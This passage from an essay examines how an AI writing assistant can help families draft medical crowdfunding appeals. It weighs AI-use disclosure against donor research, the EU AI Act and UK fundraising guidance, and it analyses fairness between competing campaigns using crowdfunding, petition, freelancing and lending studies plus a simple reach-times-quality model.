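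The wording of the disclosure matters too. Kickstarter, where people mostly fund creative projects, has required creators to explain their use of AI since August 2023. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared AI-related projects with others before and after the rule, and estimate that the rule cut the money AI-related projects raised by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. Kickstarter backers usually expect a product, and AI may affect its quality, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what would happen with appeals for hospital bills. The drop was smaller when disclosures were specific and sounded authentic, and larger when they were very upbeat. Four randomized online experiments supported this. An organizer who discloses AI use should probably say plainly what the AI did and leave out any enthusiasm about the technology.

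### Whether silence wrongs donors

*Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 1,020 American donors, in which 77% called transparency about AI very important. But 32.3% said they would be less likely to give after a charity announced that it used AI, and 11% said they would be more likely. The share who would be less likely has barely changed since 2024, although far more donors are now very familiar with AI, so this reluctance may not fade as people get used to it.

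Organizers have an incentive to think disclosure is unnecessary. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people about imaginary cases. Those who took the reader's perspective thought disclosure was more necessary than those who took the writer's. When a writer let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure was more necessary, while writers thought it was less necessary. The cases involved texts such as job applications, tutorials and stories, not appeals for money, but Renee might well underestimate how necessary donors think disclosure is.

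Still, withholding information that donors want doesn't always wrong them. If Renee doesn't mention the assistant, some readers will wrongly believe that she chose the words. Readers are slightly mistaken in the same way when a writer uses a spell-checker, and fully mistaken when a friend in marketing rewrites the whole page or a professional fundraiser drafts a letter for a charity's director to sign. Hardly anyone thinks those readers have been cheated. Fang and colleagues point out that people normally credit human collaborators, but their main examples are research papers and art, where the credit itself is valuable. Donors don't give to Paul to reward his sister's writing. They do need to know about a fundraiser's commission, because it affects where their money goes.

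Donors give less when they learn that an AI helped write an appeal, but that alone doesn't oblige anyone to tell them. Donors also gave more when a fundraising page showed a white face, yet fundraisers don't have to state their race. They have to disclose information only if it bears on something donors have good reason to care about, such as whether Paul is really hurt and where the money will go.

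A stranger who knows how easily AI can write a convincing page about an invented patient might sensibly trust a well-written page less. But a fraudster won't add a label saying that an AI helped, so a stranger who relies on such labels will mainly end up distrusting honest people. Details the stranger can check, such as how Renee knows Paul and what the bill covers, are better protection against fraud.

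Readers' inferences from a personal voice are harder to dismiss. If Renee's page says "I lie awake worrying about how he'll pay", readers will believe her. If the assistant made that up, the sentence is false, and a note about AI at the bottom wouldn't make it true. If Renee told the assistant she can't sleep, it's true even though the phrasing isn't hers. So the rule about tracing facts to her notes has to cover her feelings too, and she has to read the appeal and agree that it represents her.

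Some readers will take a carefully written page as a sign of how much Renee cares. She does care, though she spent less time on the page than they think. An assistant shouldn't encourage that mistake about her effort. "I've spent three nights trying to find the right words" would be a lie about how the page was written, which she has so far just not mentioned. If a cousin asks whether she wrote the page herself, Renee should say that she had help from an AI, and the assistant shouldn't help her deny it.

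Not mentioning the AI's help is harder to defend in a private message. An old friend who gets a page-long thank-you from Renee will value it partly because she made the effort to write it. The assistant could suggest two or three things to mention and let her write the note herself, even if it comes out clumsy.

With those exceptions, fundraisers don't seem to wrong donors by not mentioning that an AI helped draft an appeal. But Renee shouldn't present an AI-generated picture of Paul in a hospital bed as a photo, because readers treat photos as evidence of what happened. A real snapshot from her phone would serve her better anyway.

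### People who can't easily write without help

A strict disclosure rule would most burden the people with the best reasons to use an assistant. Fang and colleagues found that people thought disclosure more necessary when the writer couldn't have produced the text without AI. Such writers include a woman who speaks little English or a man who hasn't been able to type since his stroke. Unlike fluent writers, they can't avoid the penalty for disclosure by writing without the assistant.

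Explaining why they used AI may soften the penalty fundraisers face for disclosing it, but it can also force them to reveal something private. A man with dyslexia might have to tell everyone he knows about it to explain why he used AI. Nobody would expect a stroke patient to name the daughter who typed his letter, and it's hard to see why he should have to mention software if he has approved the text.

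Disclosure can also help these writers. If a woman's friends know her English is halting, a flawless page might make them wonder whether someone has taken over her account. She can remove the doubt by writing, "I wrote this in Portuguese, and an AI helped me put it into English," and she can post the original underneath. The assistant should explain the English draft to her in Portuguese, since she can't approve a text she doesn't understand.

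### What the law, the platforms and the regulators require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets its transparency rules, applies from August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but not Article 50 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). The article covers providers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who use them (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), AI-generated images, video and audio must carry clear labels and machine-readable marks, and chatbots must tell people that they are talking to an AI. A charity's fundraising chatbot therefore can't pose as a member of staff.

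The Act is more lenient about text. The version the EU adopted in 2024 requires deployers to label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, they don't have to label it if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers, so a woman in Lyon who posts an AI-written appeal for her brother has no duty under Article 50 to label it. A charity's letter about a famine might count as informing the public, but the exception should cover it if staff review the letter and the charity takes editorial responsibility for it.

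Providers have a separate duty to make generated text detectable by machines, except when the AI does standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. Correcting Renee's spelling would probably fall within the exception, while drafting a page from her notes probably wouldn't. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text. Text watermarks are usually patterns in word choice that software can detect and readers can't see, though heavy rewriting can remove them. Someone with the right software may therefore be able to tell that an AI helped even if the organizer doesn't mention it, which is one more reason not to claim sole authorship.

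No U.S. federal law seems to require a private organizer to label an AI-written appeal, and GoFundMe's terms don't seem to either.

British charities have more guidance. The Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising* asks them to be transparent in proportion to the risk of misleading donors. Sometimes a published AI policy is enough, and sometimes donors need to know about a particular use. A person must check AI content for accuracy, fairness and legality before the charity uses it. *Putting public trust at the heart of AI in fundraising*, by Winyard, gives an example of good practice in which AI drafts an appeal, a member of staff checks every fact and approves the final version, and the charity publishes its AI policy. The example doesn't include a label on the appeal, and charities can probably rely on it because Winyard is the regulator's policy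 director. The regulator also expects companies that sell AI tools to charities to reflect its guidance, according to UK Fundraising's *Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too*.

A charity can follow all of this and still upset donors. YouGov asked 2,097 people in the UK about AI-written, human-checked stories based on the real experiences of people a charity had helped. Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026) reports that 44% found this unacceptable and 31% acceptable. For fictional stories or images of typical beneficiaries, the figures were 69% and 12%.

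In June 2026, regulators issued guidance for individuals who raise money for British charities. The recommendations reported in Civil Society's *Regulators issue joint fundraising guidance for members of the public* (2026) include naming the charity, setting a target and a time limit, and telling donors about expenses. They are about where the money goes, which is also what Paul's donors most need to know.

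### Three ways an assistant can handle it

An assistant can write the appeal without mentioning disclosure. Renee already has four questions to answer and a bill to find, and a warning about AI might make her feel she has done something shameful. By saying nothing, the assistant also treats its help like a friend's. But some organizers won't have thought about what to say if a relative asks whether an AI helped, and some will post on platforms that require disclosure, such as Kickstarter.

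The assistant can instead leave the appeal as it is and mention the choice to Renee in one sentence under the draft: "You don't have to say that you had help writing this, but you should tell anyone who asks." If she wants to know how disclosure might affect donations, the assistant should tell her that donors in experiments have often given less, though the participants were mostly strangers. Withholding that to encourage openness would be a small deception. A brief note takes her a few seconds to read and leaves the decision with the person who knows her readers, so it seems the best default for personal appeals.

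The third option is to put a short disclosure in the draft. That makes sense if the organizer asks for one, if the platform or the law requires it, or if her friends will notice that the page doesn't sound like her. The assistant shouldn't add one without asking, because the loss would fall on Paul. For Renee, the line could be:

> I gave an AI assistant my notes about Paul, and it helped me write this. I've checked everything here against what I know and against his hospital bill.

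The second sentence has to be true before she posts it. It may also reassure donors more than the first. In Give.org's *Public Perception of AI-Generated Charity Appeals*, 55% of participants said they would be discouraged from giving to an appeal with AI images if no member of staff had verified its accuracy.

Unlike an outside assistant, a platform with its own drafting tool, such as GoFundMe, could tell every visitor that many organizers use AI to write their pages. Donors would then expect it, and no single family would lose donations for being the one that admitted it.

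## Fairness between people who need money

An assistant that helps Renee with her brother's appeal also helps thousands of other families, some of whom are asking the same people for money. Help that is good for one family may have different effects once everybody has it. It might make the competition fairer, because weak writers have the most to gain. Families might instead compete to write better pages and end up with the same share of the money. Or donors might stop treating a well-written page as a sign of anything and go by something else. AI already helps write most of the titles on GoFundMe.

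### A forecast that favors weaker campaigns

The most hopeful evidence comes from Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Unlock Crowdfunding Success for Small Businesses*. They collected 11,274 campaigns that American small businesses ran on GoFundMe in 2020, over 40% of which raised nothing. They trained a statistical model that predicted, mostly from a campaign's text, whether it would raise any money, and was right 81% of the time. Then they had GPT-4 rewrite 500 descriptions to thank donors, explain why the need was urgent and mention a matching grant. GoFundMe was offering $500 to any small business that raised at least $500.

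| Campaigns | Predicted chance of raising money, original text | Predicted chance, GPT-4 rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Had raised nothing | 25.1% | 41.1% |
| Had raised something | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| All 500 | 33.2% | 45.1% |

On these numbers, the rewrites halved the gap between the two groups, from about 25 percentage points to 12. Adding thanks also made a bigger difference for campaigns run by women and campaigns in less educated cities, both of which were already less likely to get funding.

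But nobody posted the rewritten pages, so these figures are a model's forecasts, not actual donations. On average, the model gave campaigns that had raised money only about a 50% chance of doing so, which suggests that its percentages are rough. It also learned from pages that people had written without AI. A café owner who thought to thank donors in 2020 probably also answered messages and shared the link, but having GPT-4 add a thank-you doesn't mean the owner will do those things.

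Ye and colleagues tested 16 of the campaigns on 263 people, and 83% preferred the GPT-4 version to the original. Length explains only part of this preference, because 82% also preferred the GPT-4 version to one that GPT-4 had only made longer. But participants chose between two versions of the same campaign, which donors never do. Three in ten also said the matching grant had influenced them, but a family with a hospital bill usually has no grant to mention.

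Some of the advice would carry over to medical appeals. The most useful single feature for the model's predictions was whether the description made clear that a small business was asking. Many medical campaigns leave out something equally basic, such as the diagnosis, and an assistant can help all of them add it without making any page less useful to donors. Urgency is different because about 80% of the small businesses already explained why their need was urgent, and if the rest did too, urgency would no longer distinguish anyone.

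### Better petitions, fewer signatures

Change.org, a petition website, has already run something close to an experiment that would test the forecast. It added an AI drafting tool in 2023, and people in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access ten weeks before people in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions and compared the changes in Australia with those in the other three countries. They estimate that people with access to the tool used it for more than half of their petitions.

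| | Usual level | Change with access to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +55 words |
| Reading level | Grade 8 | +1.5 grades |
| Average similarity between petitions (1 = identical) | 0.58 | +0.055 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | about 27% | −1.1 points (could be chance) |
| Share reaching 10 signatures | about 28% | −4.65 points |

Readers rated the petitions from the AI period as clearly better written and more persuasive, yet a smaller share of them reached 10 signatures. The true drop could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 7.7 percentage points.

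Before the tool launched, longer petitions with a more varied vocabulary tended to do well. Access to the tool made petitions longer and their vocabulary more varied, but they didn't succeed more often. After the launch, ratings of a petition's quality predicted its success only weakly, or even predicted failure. A model trained on the older petitions would have forecast a large improvement, just as the GoFundMe model did.

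The tool didn't level outcomes either. Corpus and colleagues looked at 3,147 people whose first petition had drawn no comments in its first month. Those who had the tool for their second attempt did no better than those who didn't. The number of people writing petitions stayed about the same, so an influx of careless newcomers can't explain the results.

An arms race between petitions competing for the same readers would explain why average results didn't improve, but not why they got worse. The researchers suggest three reasons for the decline. The tool may have improved the wording but not the substance, and its titles tended to be less specific. Readers may have suspected AI, although the site didn't tell them about it during those weeks. Petition creators may have felt that a petition they hadn't written wasn't really theirs, and so shared it less. The last explanation best fits petitions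 that people rated highly but few signed, though the researchers had no data on sharing.

Signing a petition, unlike donating, is free, and Change.org's 2023 tool could write a whole draft from one short description without asking the questions a careful assistant would. A modern assistant working from Renee's notes should do better. Still, Change.org is the largest real test of AI help with public appeals, and its results are consistent with those of the smaller crowdfunding study, which found lower donations after a writing tool was introduced.

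### When everyone can write a good letter

Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling offers an explanation of why better-written texts can stop persuading readers. He argued that a signal is informative only if it is harder for some people to produce than for others. A worker who understood a job could write a good application fairly easily, while one who didn't would have needed far more time, so a good application was evidence that the applicant understood the job. If anyone can produce a good application in seconds, it no longer gives employers that evidence.

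Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Before LLMs became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterward, the advantage shrank sharply, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In their simulation of a market where proposals reveal nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

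The actual effects on the same site were milder than the simulated ones. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote their cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million letters from before and after the tool's release. Workers who had written the least tailored letters improved the most. But the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and it weakened even for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, and the link between those scores and replies strengthened by 22%. The amount of hiring didn't change.

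So the tool made the quality of people's writing more equal and, partly for that reason, made writing matter less. People who didn't use it didn't keep their old advantage. This is a strong argument against refusing to help on the grounds that polished appeals are devaluing honest ones, because the family an assistant turns away suffers the devaluation anyway.

An employer reads job applications to find the best worker, so it is a real loss if good letters stop identifying that person. A donor reads an appeal to learn whether someone needs help, and elegant prose is poor evidence of that. It mostly shows that the writer had schooling, free time or a friend in marketing. If donors stop rewarding elegant prose, a family that writes poorly but urgently needs money could benefit.

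*Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies a closer parallel, in which people ask strangers for loans. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the borrowers' descriptions in 231,144 loan requests from 2007 and 2008 on Prosper, an American lending site. The texts became better written, more alike and less useful for telling who would repay. Using a model that imitated the lenders, the researchers estimated that lenders' returns would fall from 23.9% to 14.5% if they kept judging requests as before, but would recover to 20.6% if they relied more on hard facts such as credit records.

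Borrowers with poor credit gained from the better writing, but a description in their own words no longer helped them show that they were more reliable than their credit scores implied. A patient who has few contacts but writes well could lose a similar advantage, because her page might once have stood out and would now resemble everyone else's.

How fair this is depends on what donors use instead of the writing. They might look at how much a campaign has already raised, who has shared it, or whose face is in the photo, all of which favor people who already do well. Freelancer.com also orders the applications employers see by reputation score, and GoFundMe's search has similarly favored popular campaigns. Yazdani and colleagues want platforms to explain how they rank and promote campaigns, which becomes more important if the text matters less. Facts that donors can check, such as an itemized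 bill or a signed note from the patient's pastor, would be a fairer replacement because poor families can provide them about as easily as rich ones.

Donors may be slow to change their habits. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI use is widespread. On Freelancer.com, the link between tailored letters and replies weakened more among employers who had hired recently. Most of Paul's friends see only a few appeals a year, so they have had little chance to notice that the pages are getting more alike.

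### Whether one family's gain is another's loss

If people have a fixed amount to give, a better appeal for Paul takes money from somebody else. If they can give more when they have a good reason, it may not take money from anyone. The earlier comparison between honest organizers and fraudsters depended heavily on which of these is true.

The best evidence that giving can grow comes from disasters. In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) studied how people responded to major fundraising appeals. Their data covered more than 100,000 people in Britain and 4.5 million donations, according to the University of Bristol's *Why We Give to Charities and When*. The appeals raised donations to the charities behind them, and those donations didn't fall later to offset the increase. Other charities also received more at first and then less, which suggests that people had only brought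 those gifts forward. The donors studied had special accounts for giving to charity, so their giving may be more flexible than most people's.

*Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) used American tax records to study giving after 327 deadly tornadoes between 2002 and 2017. A tornado is a good natural experiment because nobody can predict where it will strike. For each death, people in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path gave about $2 million more to charity. Charities near the path received over $1 million more per death, and the researchers found no loss for charities farther away.

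This rules out a completely fixed supply, but it doesn't settle the question for medical crowdfunding. The tax records include only tax-deducted donations to registered charities. If a man in Oklahoma gave $100 to the Red Cross after a tornado and therefore didn't give to his neighbor's GoFundMe page, the records wouldn't show the gift he skipped. A tornado also creates new need, and people may give more because there is more suffering to relieve, whereas rewriting Paul's appeal doesn't increase his need.

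An advertising experiment is closer to what an assistant does, because it changed how well a charity asked, not how much help anyone needed. Adena and Hager (2024), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, randomly chose which of 7,686 German postal codes would see Facebook videos for Save the Children in November 2017. Donations to Save the Children rose by about 14% through the end of the year. But a group of 23 similar charities seemed to lose donations in the same places. Children's projects on a large donation site also seemed to lose donations there, at least during the two weeks of the campaign.

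The estimates are so imprecise that the loss to the 23 charities could easily have been small or zero. Taken at face value, the losses exceed Save the Children's gain and imply that the videos reduced giving overall, which is hard to believe. The pattern still makes sense, since a donor who has just helped hungry children is more likely to skip another children's charity than an animal shelter.

A review that Deryugina and Marx quote calls the wider evidence "decidedly mixed". A reasonable guess is that better appeals bring in some new money and take some from the most similar causes. In medical crowdfunding, those causes are other sick people with the same friends. If another roofer on Paul's crew gets cancer in November, the two families will ask the same dozen men for money, and $50 for Paul's ankle may well come out of what those men would have given for chemotherapy.

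The assistant can't settle that competition. It has no information about the other roofer, and even if it did, it would have no good way to decide whose family should get the weaker appeal. But it can avoid making the competition harsher, for example by leaving out lines that urge readers to give to Paul before anyone else.

### Reach times quality

A small model shows how much fairer AI writing help could make the outcome. Suppose that two campaigns compete for donations and that each one's share depends on its reach (how many people see it) multiplied by the quality of its text. If *r* is reach and *q* is quality, the first campaign's share is

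*r*₁*q*₁ / (*r*₁*q*₁ + *r*₂*q*₂)

The first family reaches 400 people with a text that scores 8 out of 10. The second reaches 100 people with a text that scores 4.

| What changes | First campaign | Second campaign | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 × 8 = 3,200 | 100 × 4 = 400 | 89% and 11% |
| AI brings both texts to 8 | 400 × 8 = 3,200 | 100 × 8 = 800 | 80% and 20% |
| Only the first family gets help, and its text reaches 9 | 400 × 9 = 3,600 | 100 × 4 = 400 | 90% and 10% |
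| Both texts improve by one point | 400 × 9 = 3,600 | 100 × 5 = 500 | 88% and 12% |
| Both texts are at 8, and the second family doubles its reach | 400 × 8 = 3,200 | 200 × 8 = 1,600 | 67% and 33% |

If both texts are equally good, the second family's share nearly doubles to 20%, but that is still only a quarter of what the first family gets. The remaining difference comes entirely from reach. The split would also be 80 to 20 if donors ignored the writing, since quality would then drop out of the formula. If the families competed to improve their texts and both went from 8 to 10, they would do more work and end up with the same shares.

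The second family is worst off when only the first gets help. That could happen if the best assistants cost money, if they work well only in English, or if cautious assistants turn away people whose notes are short and confused. It could also happen if every assistant refused to help, because the first family is more likely to know a good writer.

Help also has a larger effect for the family with more readers. If each unit is worth a dollar, one extra point of quality adds $400 to the first campaign's total and only $100 to the second's. When both texts improve by one point, the second family's share of the money rises slightly, but the gap between the families grows from $2,800 to $3,100. Whether that is fairer depends on whether we care about shares or dollars. A family needs dollars to pay a bill, and the second family does get $100 more.

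The result here also depends on whether total giving is fixed. With one dollar per unit and no limit on total giving, bringing both texts to 8 gives the second family an extra $400 and costs the first nothing. If donors have only $3,600 between them, the second family gains $320 and the first loses the same amount. Some people would still call this an improvement, but not if the first family had the larger bill.

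The numbers are invented, and doubling the second text's quality is a generous estimate of what AI help would do. If AI help raised the second campaign's total by 12%, the top of the earlier estimate, and did nothing for the first, the second campaign's share would rise from 11% to 12%. The model also assumes that all readers are equally able to give, but the readers of a poor family's page often have little to spare, which would make the outcome less equal. It also leaves out the chance that a better text gets more people to share the second family's link, which would make the outcome more equal.

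The evidence suggests that AI assistance makes appeals somewhat more equal in quality but has almost no effect on how unequally money is distributed. An assistant that helps only some families could make that inequality worse, and one that helps everybody is unlikely to change it much.

### Crowdfunding in place of health coverage

Critics of medical crowdfunding make the more basic objection that sick people shouldn't have to compete for donations at all, and that better appeals help preserve a system that makes them compete. Each successful page suggests that people without coverage can manage. Failures are harder to see, partly because unfunded campaigns tend to disappear from the site. Hospitals and insurers may also come to count on donations. A family that spends its evenings promoting a campaign has less energy to fight its insurer or push to change the law.

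The objection is right that donations, unlike insurance, don't go to people just because they are ill. People who crowdfund also need friends with money, and in the model, even a perfect writing assistant doesn't change that.

It is much less clear that helping with appeals delays better coverage. Nobody seems to have measured whether successful campaigns make voters or politicians less willing to pay for health care, and they could make them more willing. Some of an insured roofer's friends may decide the system needs fixing when they read on his page that he owes $7,400 for a broken ankle.

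Meer and Tajali (2021) studied how public money affects crowdfunding on DonorsChoose, a site where American public school teachers ask for classroom supplies. When school budgets rose, donations fell slightly, entirely because of changes in the requests teachers posted. This suggests that people ask strangers for less when public funding covers more. The finding doesn't show whether governments spend less when donors give more, as the critics fear.

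Refusing to write appeals would be a strange way to protest against how Americans pay for health care. It would leave Paul with a larger debt in order to make the system's failure more obvious, and he hasn't agreed to that. It would also achieve very little, because AI help has only a small effect on donations. If a better text adds $200 to a typical campaign, neither providing nor withholding it can do much to affect whether the system survives.

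The objection applies more strongly to a company that advertises crowdfunding as an answer to medical debt. An assistant can avoid adding to the impression that it is one. If Renee asks whether the page will cover the bill, the assistant should tell her that most medical campaigns fall well short of their goals. It can also help her write to her representative about hospital prices if she asks. It shouldn't turn Paul's appeal into a political statement unless the family wants one.

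### What an assistant can do for the family with less

An assistant that treats every request identically will favor people who write well. A lawyer who pastes in two pages of dates, costs and anecdotes gets a vivid appeal. A night-shift cleaner who types "my son need operation pls help" gets a generic one, because the assistant has nothing else to work with. To give the cleaner an appeal of the same quality, the assistant has to do more than it did for the lawyer. It can ask what the operation is for, what it costs, and what the boy is like.

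Editing can bring back the same inequality. On Freelancer.com, most people sent the AI's letter almost unchanged, and those who had written well before the tool arrived spent more time revising its drafts. Cui and colleagues found that when a given worker spent one standard deviation longer on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted applications. Editing may not have caused all of this difference, since people may take more care over jobs that suit them. An assistant can still help a less confident writer revise by pointing to one sentence and asking, "Is this how you would put it?"

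Corpus and colleagues suggest making people type more or edit the draft before they post, so the text feels like theirs. This might help with sharing, but it would be hardest on the users who most need the help. Asking one optional question seems a reasonable compromise. The answer would also make the page less like everyone else's, since a detail such as Maddie's spilled coffee is particular to one family. An assistant that writes thousands of appeals should be wary of reusing any opening or phrase, even one that works well the first time.

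Language affects both the quality of an appeal and how many people can read it. An organizer who thinks in Spanish or Vietnamese will give better notes in that language, and the assistant can interview her in it and draft in English for her coworkers. It can also write a version for relatives who don't read English. Models generally write best in the languages with the most training text, so for a less common language the assistant should suggest that another speaker read the draft before she posts it.

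Advice on sharing may help a family with few contacts more than further polishing of its appeal. In the model, doubling the second family's reach raises its share from 20% to 33%, a larger gain than it gets from improving its text. GoFundMe's advice on AI includes using it to plan how to share a fundraiser. For a small network, the plan might include a short message to each of ten people, a request that three of them forward it, and a note to someone who knows many others, such as a union representative or a coach. The assistant can draft all of these in a minute. It can't give the family richer friends, and if every family gets the same advice, some of the benefit will cancel out. But the advice would still help the many organizers who never do more than post the link once.

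Reducing Paul's hospital bill would help him without taking donations from other patients' campaigns. US federal tax rules require nonprofit hospitals to have a written financial assistance policy, but many patients don't know to ask for it. If the hospital forgave half of Paul's $7,400 bill, he would save $3,700, well above what the median medical campaign raises. The assistant can tell Renee which office to call, list the documents the hospital is likely to ask for, and draft the application. It can do the same for an appeal against an insurer's refusal.

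An assistant should offer this help to everyone who mentions a medical bill, since it can't reliably tell from a few lines who is poor. It should offer the help alongside the draft rather than in place of it, because applications take weeks and hospitals can refuse. The poorest organizers also need to know before they publish that some public benefits have strict limits on income or savings, and that donations paid into a patient's own account can put her over them. A campaign that raises $2,000 for a disabled woman could cost her more than that in lost benefits, so the assistant should suggest that she check with her caseworker first.
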